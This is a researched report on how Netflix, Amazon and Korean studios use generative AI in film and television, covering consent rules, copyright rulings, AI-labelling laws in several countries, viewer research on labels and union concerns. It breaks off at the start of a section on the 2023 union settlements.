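Netflix generally does not ask for consent to changes that are customary in film-making, such as removing wind noise, correcting the pitch of a voice or tidying a costume. It is hard to tell whether a change like the younger faces in *Happy Gilmore 2* counts as customary, because cosmetic changes are on the list of customary ones, but the chart says productions must refer any change to a performer's age to Netflix for consent and legal review.

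Once an actor has agreed to a digital replica, the production can use it without asking again for reshoots that stay close to the script, stunts too dangerous for a person, and scenes in which a mask hides the actor's face. Netflix does not allow a production to reuse a model trained on the actor for another title or a pitch unless everyone involved expressly agrees.

### Who owns a generated shot

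Copyright is another reason for Netflix's caution about final footage. A studio makes money from a film partly because it can stop others from copying it, and US copyright law protects only what a human created.

The main official guidance is the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025), which followed a consultation that drew more than 10,000 comments. The agency summarised it in *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025). Copyright can protect a generative model's output only if a person determined enough of its expressive elements. Writing prompts alone is not enough. A person can meet this standard by creatively arranging or modifying the output, or by supplying their own work that remains perceptible in it. Including generated material in a larger human work does not remove that work's protection.

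Suppose a series opens with a ten-second view of Philadelphia in 1776 that an artist generated from a text prompt. Copyright would still protect the series, including its script, filmed scenes and the editor's arrangement of the shots. Copying an entire episode would infringe that copyright, but copying only the ten seconds into another film might not, because no human determined what the picture looked like.

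The copyright claim would be stronger if the artist had painted the first frame and the model had only animated it, since the painting would still be visible in the result. A compositor who combines a generated crowd with filmed actors also makes creative choices that copyright can protect, though it might not protect the crowd on its own. Methods that give artists more control over a model could therefore help a studio legally as well as artistically. No court is known to have applied the Copyright Office's test to a shot made with these methods.

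Ownership matters most for characters and designs that a studio wants to use again, and the commercial risk is much lower for something like a generated cloud in the background of one shot. Netflix gives a generated companion for Young-hee, the giant killer doll in *Squid Game*, as an example of a use that needs written approval. If a model designed the new doll without enough human input, Netflix could have trouble stopping other companies from selling toys that copy the doll's original features.

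The courts have so far settled only the extreme case, in which nobody claims to be the human author. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register the copyright for a picture that he said his "Creativity Machine" had made on its own. A federal appeals court ruled against him in 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal on March 2, 2026 (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). The appeals court's ruling therefore stands, but the Supreme Court, which gave no reasons, has not endorsed it.

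Film companies have more at stake in *Allen v. Perlmutter*, a case in a federal court in Colorado. Jason Allen used the image generator Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. According to Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough*, he refined the picture with more than 600 prompts and compares his use of AI to a photographer's use of a camera. US courts have accepted photographs as works of authorship since the nineteenth century. The Copyright Office responds that the law protects only expression that came from a human. In its *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed on January 16, it asked the judge to rule in its favour without a trial.

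The case was still undecided in early July, when Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) described Allen's arguments. If he wins, studios will have a stronger argument that an artist who directs a model through hundreds of attempts is the author of the resulting shot. But one trial court's decision would not bind courts elsewhere, and many of Netflix's titles come from countries with their own copyright laws.

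### What the rules leave out

The rules apply to companies that work with Netflix, and they give viewers no right to know what a production has reported. A production can follow all of them without mentioning AI in the credits. Netflix does say that audiences should be able to trust what they see and hear, and it tells partners to avoid material that people could mistake for a real event. Its example is a fake news report in which a real journalist appears to say something they never said. The rule is harder to apply to documentaries. For example, it is unclear whether it covers the movements that AI added to old photographs in *14th*, and Netflix has apparently not said whether it reviewed those shots under this rule.

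Outsiders also cannot tell how well productions comply. Netflix does not publish how many requests it receives, how many it refuses or what happens to a partner that reports nothing. Mark Lezama, a copyright litigator, said in Knobbe Martens' *Mark Lezama Discusses Netflix's AI Content Policy with World Trademark Review* that the rules can reduce Netflix's legal and reputational risk but will work only if partners follow them. A vendor that uses generative inpainting to erase a microphone may consider it ordinary clean-up and not report it.

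Netflix may have based its figure of roughly 300 titles on these reports, since they would give it a list of productions. If so, the figure would include titles whose makers reported using AI only for a mood board, and miss those whose makers did not report their use of AI. It might also include productions whose makers reported a plan to use AI and then dropped it.

Netflix has a conflict of interest when one of its own companies does the work. If Eyeline generates a shot for a Netflix series, Netflix both approves the shot and owns the company that made it. Performers' consent is a partial check because it has to come from someone outside Netflix, but many effects shots contain no performers.

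The rules on final footage also seem out of date. In 2025 Netflix advised partners to keep generated material temporary, but by July 2026 it was reporting that GenAI work was most concentrated in post-production and was promoting finished sequences made with it to shareholders. Both can be true, because post-production includes temporary material and partners can get approval for the rest. But if generated shots are now common in finished titles, Netflix either gives written approval routinely or has found a faster way to give it, such as approving a vendor's whole process once. The published rules do not describe any such arrangement, and a new partner who read only the five principles could easily conclude, as Tubefilter did, that Netflix does not accept generated footage.

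## Generative AI at other studios and in Korean film

Companies other than Netflix also use GenAI in finished films and series. An Amazon series has a public count of its AI-made shots, but no Netflix title is known to have one. In Korea, features such as *Raphael* consist entirely of generated images. No other large studio is known to have said how many of its titles use GenAI, so outsiders cannot tell whether 300 is a lot for a company of Netflix's size.

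### Amazon and *House of David*

The production company Wonder Project makes *House of David*, a drama about the biblical king, for Amazon's Prime Video. The show's creator, Jon Erwin, has discussed his use of AI in more detail than most producers. The first season, released in 2025, used AI in 73 of its 850 effects shots, or about 9 per cent, according to *Amazon Prime Video uses AI to bring epic scenes to life*, a class blog post from the Allard School of Law.

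The best-known of these shots show the origin of the giant Goliath. The crew filmed actors against green screens and used AI to create a dark sky, rain, mountains and winged angels, according to the Miami Herald's *Why 'House of David' director thinks AI can save Hollywood jobs*. *House of David Speeds Up VFX and Creates Photoreal Scenes*, a case study promoting the software company Runway, says the work took a couple of weeks instead of four to five months. It also says this saved about five months, but the reduction it describes would save less than that.

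For the second season, the number rose to between 350 and 400. TheWrap's *‘House of David’ Showrunner Defends Using 5x More AI in Season 2* calls these "images", while Cord Cutters News' *Amazon Leans Hard into AI for Biblical Epic ‘House of David’* calls them visual effects shots. Both articles relied on Wired's reporting. "Shots" is almost certainly right, because 400 single frames would last only 17 seconds, and the season has long battle scenes with crowds of thousands.

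Erwin told Wired that his team used 10 to 15 core tools, combining image generators, video generators and software that raises resolution. At a panel in Cannes in May 2026, he said the series had to pass Amazon's normal checks for 4K high-dynamic-range pictures, FormatBiz reported. Professional crews can therefore get generated shots up to a streaming service's standard, even though the published research systems work at much lower resolutions.

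It is less clear which company's model did the work. The Chinese developer Kling takes credit for the "vast majority" of the production shots in both seasons in a press release, *Global Filmmakers Are Leveraging Kling AI to Push the Boundaries of Storytelling* (Media OutReach Newswire, 2026). That cannot mean all the shots in the series, since more than 90 per cent of the first season's effects shots did not use AI. It could be true of the AI shots alone, but Runway promotes the Goliath sequence as its own success, and the tools TheWrap lists come from Runway, Luma, Google and Adobe.

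Jeff Thomas, who directed two episodes of the second season, told the Miami Herald that each episode cost less than $5 million. Studios had thought the show would need $12 million to $15 million an episode. The higher figure is only an estimate, as with the savings claimed for Netflix titles. The production also moved part of the shoot from Greece to an LED stage in Los Angeles. Erwin declined to disclose the budget.

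Erwin went further with *The Old Stories: Moses*, a three-episode prequel starring Ben Kingsley that Amazon released in May 2026. He shot it in a week on a soundstage with a crew of 100. Cardboard boxes stood in for palace columns, and AI covered them with carvings. AI also turned 20 extras into hundreds. For the parting of the Red Sea, the team generated 18 versions of the water before filming and projected a wave onto the LED wall so Kingsley could react to it. Erwin said Kingsley's performance was off limits to AI, although the production used AI to make him look younger.

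Amazon is also developing its own tools. Chattaway's newsletter cited a Reuters report that the company planned to let industry partners test them from March 2026. Amazon has also backed Erwin's production services company, which intends to rent its stages to other studios. Netflix, by contrast, is keeping InterPositive's software for its own productions. Park (2026) notes in *Korea Rents The Pipeline* that InterPositive's patent described a business in which the owner would license the technology to studios for a share of their savings.

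### Disney and Lionsgate

Disney and Lionsgate have announced large AI deals, but the deals are little evidence of how their finished films use AI. In September 2024, Lionsgate agreed to let Runway train a custom model on its film and television library, for Lionsgate filmmakers to use before and after shooting. Disney's agreement with OpenAI, announced in December 2025, mainly concerned fan videos rather than Disney's own productions. It was to let the public make short videos with more than 200 Disney characters.

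Neither announcement included a count of AI-made shots or minutes, but the omission is weak evidence about how much either studio uses the technology. Effects companies often work for several studios, and an artist who learns to extend a crowd with AI for one client can do the same for the next.

### Why shots tell more than titles

A count of titles would not show that the second season of *House of David* had about five times as many AI shots as the first. *Raphael*, which has no filmed images, would also count the same as a drama whose designer generated one sketch of a kitchen. In *오래된 미래와 새로운 과거를 오가며*, an editorial in the Korean magazine Cine21, 송 (2026) similarly complains that the phrase "AI film" covers very different kinds of work.

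A shot count is even more useful when it comes with a total, as it does for the first season of *House of David*. But it can mislead if the shots differ in length. *Agent Kim Reactivated*, a 2026 drama from the Korean broadcaster SBS, has a generated sequence about a secret mission in North Korea. According to Park, the studio that made the sequence generated more than 2,000 shots and kept 289, which fill about three minutes, an average of about 0.6 seconds each. If the AI shots in the second season of *House of David* average three seconds, 400 of them would last 20 minutes.

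| Title | Company | Generated or altered with AI | Published measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| *House of David*, season 1 (2025) | Amazon | Goliath's origin and other effects | 73 of 850 effects shots |
| *House of David*, season 2 (2025) | Amazon | Battles, crowds and settings | 350 to 400 shots |
| *The Old Stories: Moses* (2026) | Amazon | Sets, crowds, the sea, a younger Moses | None known |
| *Agent Kim Reactivated* (2026) | SBS | One sequence | 289 shots, about three minutes |
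| *The American Experiment* (2026) | Netflix | Not specified | 17 minutes |
| *Raphael* (2026) | Mateo AI Studio and MBC C&I | Every image | 138 minutes |

At three seconds a shot, the 17 minutes in *The American Experiment* would be 340 shots, close to the number in the second season of *House of David*. Neither minutes nor shot counts show how much of each image a model generated. In *Agent Kim Reactivated*, a model generated whole images, including the face of the star, So Ji-sub. The studio's AI director said the team produced his face from text prompts without a reference photo, so the model had presumably learned it from pictures in its training data.

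### A shortage of money in Korea

Korean filmmakers have adopted GenAI at a time when conventional financing is scarce. Shackleton reports that box office revenue and capital are shrinking and that streaming services are commissioning less across Asia. Even major studios in Korea and Japan have begun to seek government funding and foreign co-producers.

Some directors say they could not have made their films without AI. Yang Ik-june, one of the three directors of *Raphael*, had never made a feature. He said in Cannes that investment was so hard to get that using AI was "not a choice but a necessity", according to Screen Daily. In the United States, Erwin says *Moses* would not exist without the technology.

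The Korean Film Council, a public body, created a fund for AI-based productions in 2026. The fund is worth 2.2 billion won, or about $1.7 million, according to the magazine series that includes 조's article. 조 reports that 134 projects applied for roughly eight feature grants, or about 17 per grant. If the entire fund went to these features, they would get an average of 275 million won each, just over a quarter of the upper estimate for *Steelay*'s budget. Demand for the grants was strong, but some producers may have chosen AI because a grant was available for it.

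Larger companies are also adopting the technology. Park cites a survey by the Korea Creative Content Agency in which 32.1 per cent of content companies were using GenAI at the end of 2025, up from 7.8 per cent two years earlier. Only 2.9 per cent had their own generative system. The drama producer Studio Dragon says work that once cost billions of won now costs millions, but it has not named the titles or tools. Most Korean companies rent their tools, and it is unclear whether they will be able to use Netflix's. Netflix did not answer when asked whether Korean and Indian effects houses counted as the "creative partners" who would get access to InterPositive.

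### From *Run to the West* to *Raphael*

Early Korean experiments were mostly short films. 조 recalls that in 2023 the models still changed characters and backgrounds from one shot to the next, which ruled out longer stories. In 2025 the director Kang Yun-sung, who later spoke on the Busan panel, released the feature *Run to the West*. He filmed professional actors on location and used AI for creatures and action scenes.

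The A.V. Club reports that the film "bombed hard" at the box office and that critics disliked more than its visuals. It also quotes a description of the film as Korea's "first fully AI-assisted feature", which can mislead readers into thinking that the actors were generated. The film's failure does not show how much the AI images hurt it, because audiences may also have disliked the story. It is even weaker evidence about Netflix's titles, which may be conventional apart from a few generated shots.

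*Raphael*, a science fiction film about an android weapon that discovers its humanity, opened in Korean cinemas in November 2026, a month after *Steelay*. Baek (2026) reports in *AI movies make leap from short clips to big screen* that the team spent 14 months editing the film to keep the characters' appearance and movements consistent. *Steelay*, which is 48 minutes shorter, took six months in total. Yang found large battles easier to generate than intimate scenes that depend on small changes of expression, whereas battles are usually harder to film on a low budget.

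Filmmakers are now trying AI in other kinds of stories. *젠플루언서* (roughly "Genfluencer"), due in January 2027, has an AI-generated main character and focuses on one woman's emotions, according to 조. Baek says earlier AI releases have shown that technical novelty alone does not sell tickets.

### Whether resistance is mainly a Hollywood matter

On the Busan panel, Kang and Netflix's Sung Q Lee suggested that East and West see AI differently and that mainly Hollywood objects, according to The A.V. Club's paraphrase. Park cites a similar observation by The Hollywood Reporter that Hollywood's creative community is deeply wary of AI, while Asia's content industry mostly sees an opportunity. The A.V. Club also relied on The Hollywood Reporter, so the two accounts are not independent.

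Several prominent Asian directors support the argument. Kim Sung-soo, director of the Korean hit *12.12: The Day*, once expected AI to kill cinema. After making an eight-minute short with it, he plans to generate a 15-minute motorway chase for his next series, according to Фильм Про's *Как создатель корейского хита «12.12*. *캐릭터는 시댄스 2.5, 대사는 클링, 음향효과는 일레븐랩스로!* (이, 2026) reports that the Seoul Independent Film Festival screened AI shorts by seven directors in 2026, including the veteran Lee Myung-se. The Chinese director Jia Zhangke, who has made three AI shorts, said in Busan that making a film or two with the technology was more useful than "emotional debates".

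But Park Sin-woo, another of the seven directors, told Chen that Korean filmmakers were still divided over AI, and more hesitant to use it for an entire production than to cut costs or replace some effects work. Yeon Sang-ho, the director of *Train to Busan*, made a four-part AI series in two weeks and thought the characters acted quite well. However, he told Baek that AI would not easily replace real actors, because it reproduces common patterns and cannot capture what makes a performer unique. Baek also describes a heated debate in the industry over creators' rights.

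Some uses of AI have met open opposition elsewhere in Asia. In Japan, where *The Dog & The Boy* was criticised, voice actors have campaigned since 2024 against unauthorised AI copies of their voices. In India, the director and the star of *Raanjhanaa* objected in 2025 when the rights holder re-released the film with an ending altered by AI.

American filmmakers are divided too. Erwin and Ben Affleck promote the tools, while the director Guillermo del Toro said he would "rather die" than use generative AI, as TheWrap reports. Attitudes may depend more on what a person stands to gain than on region. A director who can now afford a battle scene benefits, while an extra or effects artist may lose work on it. The speakers in Busan were mostly directors, executives and toolmakers, so their enthusiasm is poor evidence of what Asian crews think.

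Even promoters of generative AI now put more emphasis on humans. Shackleton also based the remark about this shift on a second Busan panel, hosted by Kling. Erwin had already said at Kling's Cannes panel in May, "We still use our crews, our department heads, real performances."

At the Motion Picture Association's 2025 seminar in Busan, the filmmaker Antonia Kim praised AI for thinking "there are no jobs that it cannot do", but said that humans would always direct it, according to the association's *From “Ice Age” to AI*. The animation director Ahn Jae-huun worried about losing a studio's distinctive style. A promise to keep people involved does not specify how many a production will hire. Kim Sung-soo, for example, made his short with a team of nine.

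## What viewers are told

Netflix does not appear to tell subscribers which titles used GenAI, either with a label in its app or in a published list. Dataconomy reports that the company requires production partners to disclose their AI plans to it. Netflix has also told shareholders roughly how many titles used GenAI. Viewers mostly learn that a particular title used it from earnings calls, interviews and reviews, sometimes weeks after the release.

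### Disclosure in Netflix's documentaries

*The American Experiment* came out on June 24, 2026. The description on Netflix's page for the series gives the year, number of episodes, age rating, genre and a short summary, but does not mention AI. A longer guide that Netflix published two days later, *The American Experiment Marks The Nation’s 250th Anniversary* (2026), warns of war re-enactments and archival footage of political violence but does not mention AI either.

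Anyone who read the guide would expect archival footage and scenes with performers. Two of the participants it lists are historical interpreters who portray a Revolutionary War regiment, so a viewer could easily mistake a generated battle for one acted out by people in costume.

On the July earnings call, 22 days after the release, Sarandos mentioned the 17 minutes of AI-enhanced footage, but even viewers who heard him could not tell which images he meant.

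POV Magazine's *What Place Does Artificial Intelligence Have in Documentaries?* (2026) argues that viewers would have little reason to question brief shots of crowds between interviews with real politicians. It calls this a "shrewd and calculated" way to introduce the technology without clearly telling viewers at the start. That is one critic's reading, but neither Netflix nor press coverage of the series has mentioned an on-screen label.

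The end credits would be a weak substitute. Netflix often shrinks them to offer the next episode, and viewers can learn little about a company's methods from its name. Eyeline, for example, makes both conventional and AI effects.

The public has learned more from interviews. Viewers found out about the altered accents in *The Brutalist* because its editor discussed them with a trade publication. Ava DuVernay discussed the animated photographs in *14th* about two months before the film reached Netflix. At the New York Film Festival, according to The A.V. Club, she compared their depth to that of a stereoscope, an old device for viewing paired pictures. But subscribers who don't follow film news could miss these comments.

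The makers of some Netflix documentaries have been more open about using generated voices. Starling Lab (2026), an academic centre that studies trust in digital records, gives the example of *The Andy Warhol Diaries*, whose makers used a generated version of Warhol's voice with his estate's cooperation and explained this publicly at length. The makers of *American Murder: Gabby Petito* also disclosed their use of a generated voice and involved Petito's family, but some viewers disliked hearing her private diary read aloud.

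### When EU law requires a label

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies to tell viewers about some AI-generated images. *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a summary by the law firm Goodwin, explains that a July amendment postponed the Act's main rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 but left Article 50 in force.

Under Article 50, a company that develops an AI system (a provider) must ensure the system adds machine-readable marks to its output. A company that uses the system professionally (a deployer) must tell viewers if the result is a deep fake. Providers of systems already on the market in August had until December 2 to add the marks, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Companies do not have to label content they generated before August 2, though the Commission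 encourages them to.

That exemption covers all of *The American Experiment* and any generated footage that the roughly 300 titles already contained when Netflix published its July letter. Because the exemption depends on when footage was generated, a film released in 2027 can include unlabelled shots generated in July 2026. European viewers may therefore see few labels at first, even if every company complies.

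The Act defines "deep fake" more broadly than the usual sense of a false video of a real person. The definition covers AI-generated or altered images, sound and video that resemble existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. In its guidelines of July 20, the European Commission (2026) interprets "existing" to include anything that could plausibly have existed, so an invented but realistic soldier can qualify but a dragon cannot. A company can make a deep fake without intending to deceive anyone, because the test is how the intended and foreseeable audience would understand the images. The guidelines do not bind courts, but regulators are likely to follow them.

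A generated crowd behind filmed actors in a drama would probably not need a visible label. The Commission considers AI backgrounds and special effects in ordinary film production unlikely to mislead, because the audience does not expect them to be authentic. One of its examples of content that is not a deep fake is a film with real actors in front of generated buildings from an ancient city.

A production is more likely to need a disclosure when AI replaces or alters a performance, because the Commission considers fully generated actors, digital replicas and de-aging likely to mislead. A film like *Happy Gilmore 2* would probably need one if its makers generated the younger faces with AI today.

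However, the duty is lighter for dramas and comedies. If a work is evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional, the deployer still has to disclose the deep fake, but can do so in a way that does not spoil the work. The Commission gives the example of films with de-aged actors on a streaming service.

A realistic generated battle in a documentary is more likely to need a label than the crowd. The Commission lists untruthful or inauthentic images of people, places or events in documentaries among the uses likely to mislead. Its idea of authenticity includes whether real people took part, so a viewer who mistakes generated soldiers for re-enactors has formed a false belief, even if nobody expects to see real film of a battle in 1777. A production company must consider children, older people and others who may be easier to mislead, if it can foresee that they will watch.

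A different visual style could remove the need for a label. In the Commission's view, an AI-generated cartoon of a historical picture is not a deep fake, and neither is an animated background of retreating glaciers behind a science presenter. By the same reasoning, a battle scene that looks like a moving engraving would probably be exempt, because viewers could see that it was an illustration.

Documentaries sometimes qualify for the lighter duty, but the Commission wants the standard label if a deep fake is both creative and informative. The producers of a historical series with dozens of scholars would find it hard to argue that its battle scenes have no informative purpose.

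The animated photographs in *14th* would probably also count as deep fakes, because the definition includes altered images of real people, even if the production did not fabricate a person, as DuVernay says in its defence. If the production generated any of these shots on or after August 2, viewers in the EU should probably get a label.

Viewers must receive the notice by the time they first see the deep fake. *Deepfake labelling under the AI Act*, an analysis of the draft guidelines by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, explains that a label only at the end is not enough. A line in the closing credits would therefore probably not meet this requirement on its own, even for a drama. Netflix already shows an age rating at the start of many programmes, and a short AI notice beside it would be early enough and would hardly interrupt the story.

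A voluntary code of practice, published in June, gives companies a standard way to comply. Signatories agree to use icons or labels that people will notice under normal conditions, according to *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Munch, 2026). Signatories must embed these in the content unless the service can display them over the picture, as Netflix could in its app.

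It is less clear which company has to provide the label for a Netflix title. The Commission treats a company as the deployer even when contractors operate the AI system for it, if they work under its responsibility and control. Depending on the contracts, the deployer could be the effects vendor, the production company or Netflix. Only Netflix controls the app, so a production company would need Netflix's help to show a notice there.

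National authorities will do most of the enforcement. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. Gerut reports that Netflix expects revenue of at least $51 billion in 2026, 3 per cent of which would be about $1.5 billion. A missing label on one documentary would probably bring a much smaller fine.

The machine-readable marks will not help viewers much. The Commission exempts material that stays inside film production, such as a generated storyboard, but not the final output. Viewers cannot see a mark on a generated crowd, and compositing may remove or damage it. The Commission therefore does not accept these marks as a substitute for a notice that people can see or hear.

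### Laws in Asia and the United States

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. Companies that offer generative AI products or services must tell users about the AI and label its output, with a clear label for anything hard to distinguish from reality. As in the EU, they can label artistic work in a way that does not interfere with enjoyment. But these duties apply to "AI business operators", and government guidance treats a film company that only uses an AI tool as a user. A production company in Seoul could therefore generate the crowd or the battle without having to label it under this law.

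China's labelling measures, in force since September 1, 2025, are stricter. Realistic generated video generally needs visible labels on its opening image and near the player, and a hidden label in the file. A studio can ask its AI supplier for footage without visible labels, but must then label what it publishes. Unlike the EU's rules, the measures have no lighter duty for fiction, so both shots could need a label on a Chinese streaming service. Netflix does not operate its service in mainland China.

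In February 2026, India amended its rules for online intermediaries, such as social networks that carry other people's posts, to require labels on realistic synthetic video. Netflix selects and publishes its own catalogue, and India regulates such publishers separately. The labelling rule therefore does not seem to apply to either shot in Netflix's app, but it could apply if someone posted the battle on a social network.

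State laws in the United States also do not cover most film production. California's AI Transparency Act and New York's law on synthetic performers do not require a label on the crowd or the battle. The California act applies to large generative AI systems and exempts services that offer only films, television or other material that users did not create. New York's law requires advertisers to disclose synthetic performers, which are computer-generated characters that look human but do not copy an identifiable person. It exempts advertisements for films and series if the performer appears in the same way in the work itself.

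| Place | Generated crowd behind actors in a drama | Realistic generated battle in a documentary |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Probably no visible label | Probably a label, by the time the battle appears |
| South Korea | No label if the production only uses an AI tool | No label if the production only uses an AI tool |
| China | Possibly a label | Probably a label |
| India | None in Netflix's app; possible on social networks | None in Netflix's app; possible on social networks |
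| California and New York | None under the two laws above | None under the two laws above |

Netflix may therefore have to show a notice for an episode in France but not for the same episode in California. It could show the same notice everywhere, since none of these laws prevents it from telling viewers more than the minimum.

### The dispute over *What Jennifer Did*

Documentary makers were debating these questions before the EU rules applied. In April 2024, critics accused Netflix's *What Jennifer Did*, a documentary about the Canadian murder case involving Jennifer Pan, of using AI-made or AI-altered photographs of her. BGR's *Netflix is starting to use AI* pointed to an odd gap in her cheek and an overlong front tooth. The pictures accompanied a friend's description of Pan as happy and confident, so they seemed to support his description.

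Jeremy Grimaldi, an executive producer, told the *Toronto Star* that the photographs of Pan were real and that the film-makers had anonymised the background to protect the source. Visual faults suggest that AI generated her face, but do not prove it. Even by his account, viewers saw altered photographs and could not tell which parts were original. The film-makers could have disclosed the changed background in a caption without identifying the source.

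In the same week as the dispute, members of the Archival Producers Alliance, a group that finds and checks historical material for documentaries, presented draft guidelines on generative AI. According to 404 Media's *Netflix Doc ‘What Jennifer Did’ Uses AI Images*, their main concern was that undisclosed AI images could create a false historical record.

In its final guidelines, published in September 2024, the Alliance asks film-makers to consider the value of original sources before generating a substitute, keep track of generated material within the production and tell the audience about it. The guidelines are voluntary, so the Alliance cannot penalise a production that ignores them.

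Rachel Antell, a co-founder of the Alliance, describes a "contract" in which viewers can assume that what a documentary shows is true. In NBCU Academy's *Welcome to the ‘Wild West’ of Generative AI in Documentaries*, she says film-makers need to be explicit when they depart from that contract. The article suggests visual cues such as a change to sepia. Sepia would be a poor choice in a film about the 1860s, because viewers associate it with real photographs of the period.

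POV Magazine also uses the idea of a contract but comes close to the opposite conclusion about *The American Experiment*. It suggests that the series seems to keep its contract with viewers because the generated images do not interfere with the real interviews or look out of place. By Antell's standard, an image that fits in perfectly needs disclosure even more, since viewers have no other way to tell that it was generated.

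A fully AI-generated film can mislead viewers less than one plausible AI-generated picture. POV describes *Kathni Karni Ek Si*, an Indian short in which an AI-generated Mahatma Gandhi is amazed by modern developments, and few viewers would take that for a record of his life. An ordinary-looking AI-generated picture of a crowd in the 1770s is less startling, but someone could copy it into a lesson or another documentary without knowing where it came from.

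Disclosure does not answer every objection to generated images. In The A.V. Club's *AI documentaries won’t let the dead rest* (2026), the critic Monica Castillo writes that DuVernay could have staged the scenes in *14th* with actors or left the photographs alone. Searles (2026), in *14th review*, argues that animating the photographs served no narrative purpose and did not respect the people in them. Both critics already knew what a label would tell viewers, and they objected to the film-makers' choice itself.

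### Ratings, credits and thresholds

A policy brief co-written by David Rand, who studies misinformation, distinguishes between two purposes a label can have: explaining how an image was made and warning that it may mislead. The EU's deep fake rule mainly serves to warn, so it largely ignores generated backgrounds in dramas. Viewers who want to avoid all AI-made images would need a label that explains how the images were made.

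Hannan proposes that the Motion Picture Association give films an AI rating alongside their age rating. A film that used AI only to automate repetitive tasks would get a lower rating than one with entire generated sequences. The proposal is partly in line with a British poll Hannan cites, in which most people accepted AI visual effects but were far less willing to accept generated characters.

A single scale would still have to rank very different uses of AI against each other, such as 20 minutes of generated clouds in one film and ten seconds of a dead actor's face in another. The Association's film ratings also do not cover series such as *The American Experiment*, whose TV-14 rating comes from a separate television system. Netflix would need an equivalent rating for series, and someone would have to check what production companies reported.

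Credits that list each type of AI use would be more precise. For example, a credit could name the episode in which an effects company used AI to extend crowds or alter an actor's voice. Netflix could compile these credits largely from the reports it already receives from partners. If the credits appeared only at the end, Netflix could also publish them on the title's page so people could read them before watching.

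Another option is to require a label only above a threshold, such as 5 per cent of the running time. *The American Experiment*, at roughly 7 per cent, would need a label, but the 100-minute *14th* could include 60 five-second clips of animated photographs without one. A threshold based on time would work reasonably well for scenery, but documentaries would also need a rule for realistic images of real people or events, however briefly they appear.

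### Objections to labels

If any use of GenAI required a label, all 300 or so titles would have one, including any whose designers used it only for sketches, and the label would soon tell viewers very little. Axios' *Hollywood's AI disclosure dilemma* (2024) argues that a yes-or-no label cannot work because most film and television already combines human and machine work. This is a good argument for a narrower or more detailed label, but a weak one for giving viewers no information.

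Axios also notes that Hollywood has altered images since its earliest days. Productions did not have to label CGI crowds, so labelling AI-generated ones can seem arbitrary. The EU rules largely avoid this inconsistency in dramas by leaving background effects unlabelled. It remains in documentaries because Article 50 applies to a battle generated with AI but not to an equally convincing one made with older software.

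The EU's Digital Services Act, a separate law on online services, has a measure on misleading media that covers manipulated images whatever tool produced them. The measure applies to the largest online platforms and search engines. Documentary makers could adopt the same principle and disclose any realistic invented scene, including those made with conventional CGI. Viewers would then know which images recorded real events, and that probably matters more to them than what software was used.

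Film-makers also have reason to fear that an AI label will make people think less of the same work. Lucas Bellaiche, Rohin Shahi and colleagues (2023) tested this with paintings in *Humans versus AI*. AI had made every picture, but the researchers randomly labelled each one as human-created or AI-created. Participants rated the pictures labelled human-created higher on all four measures: liking, beauty, profundity and worth. Because the labels were random, the pictures' quality cannot explain the difference.

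Labels have a similar effect on news. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi ran two online experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain (*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, 2024). An AI label made headlines seem less accurate and made people less willing to share them, even when the headlines were true or a person had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline "false". It arose because participants assumed that AI had written the labelled headlines without human supervision.

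If viewers make the same assumption about films, a "made with AI" label could mislead them about a drama with one AI-generated crowd. A more specific label, such as "AI-generated crowds in episode 3", should make this less likely. Neither experiment tested feature films or series, where the story and actors may matter more than a label. The results also do not show that a lower rating is a mistake, since some people value human work for its own sake.

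A documentary that labels one generated battle but not its animated portraits might also make the portraits seem more authentic. Gordon Pennycook, Adam Bear and colleagues found a similar effect in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), for which they showed news headlines to 5,271 people. When some false headlines had warnings, participants judged the headlines without warnings to be more accurate than a comparison group did. To avoid this, film-makers would have to label generated images consistently.

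### What awards bodies ask

Awards bodies can also ask film-makers about AI. Hannan reports that the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, which awards the Oscars, considers only roles demonstrably performed by humans for its acting prizes. It will examine how films used generative AI and how much of the authorship was human. In its rules for the 2026 Emmys, the Television Academy reserved the right to ask about AI in submitted programmes.

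Under these rules, studios may have to give the awards body information that viewers do not get. Neither academy is known to require an on-screen AI credit or to publish the answers it receives. Hannan suggests that a public AI rating would let awards bodies state more clearly how much AI they accept. Without one, a studio could explain a generated sequence to Oscar or Emmy officials and not tell viewers about it.

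## Jobs, pay and union contracts

Many film workers in the United States have a stronger right than viewers to know about GenAI, because their unions negotiated one. Their contracts apply to Netflix through the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for Netflix, Disney, Warner Bros. Discovery and Amazon, according to ABC News' *Hollywood crews, studios reach tentative contract deal*. The contracts give workers rights over their likenesses, their pay and how employers introduce the tools, but very few require a production to hire as many people as it did before.

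### Whose work the tools touch

The table lists uses of generative AI that Sarandos, Lee or the July letter named, and the people who usually do that work. The last column is an inference, since Netflix has not reported how any department's hours changed.

| Occupation | Related use Netflix has named | Possible change in the work |
|---|---|---|
| Concept artists and set designers | Set references, set-dressing concepts | Fewer drawings by hand for each design |
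| Storyboard and previs artists | Previs, shot planning | Fewer hours for each sequence |
| Set builders | "Worldbuilding" establishing shots | Less to build if the image replaces a set |
| Background actors | Enhanced crowds, historical battles | Fewer people hired for a day |
| Effects artists | Crowds, battles, preparing sequences | Fewer hours for each shot, possibly more shots |
| Editors and assistants | Editing | New tasks, such as generating a temporary shot |
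| Dubbing actors | Delivery, with no dubbing example | Depends on whether the tool replaces the voice |

The same tool can affect two crafts differently. A generated picture of a kitchen may replace a day of a concept artist's work, but carpenters still have to build the kitchen. An editor who generates a temporary effect does work that an assistant or a vendor used to do. In dubbing, someone still has to speak the new lines if software only matches the actor's lips to the new language, but not if the voice is synthetic.

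### The settlements of 2023

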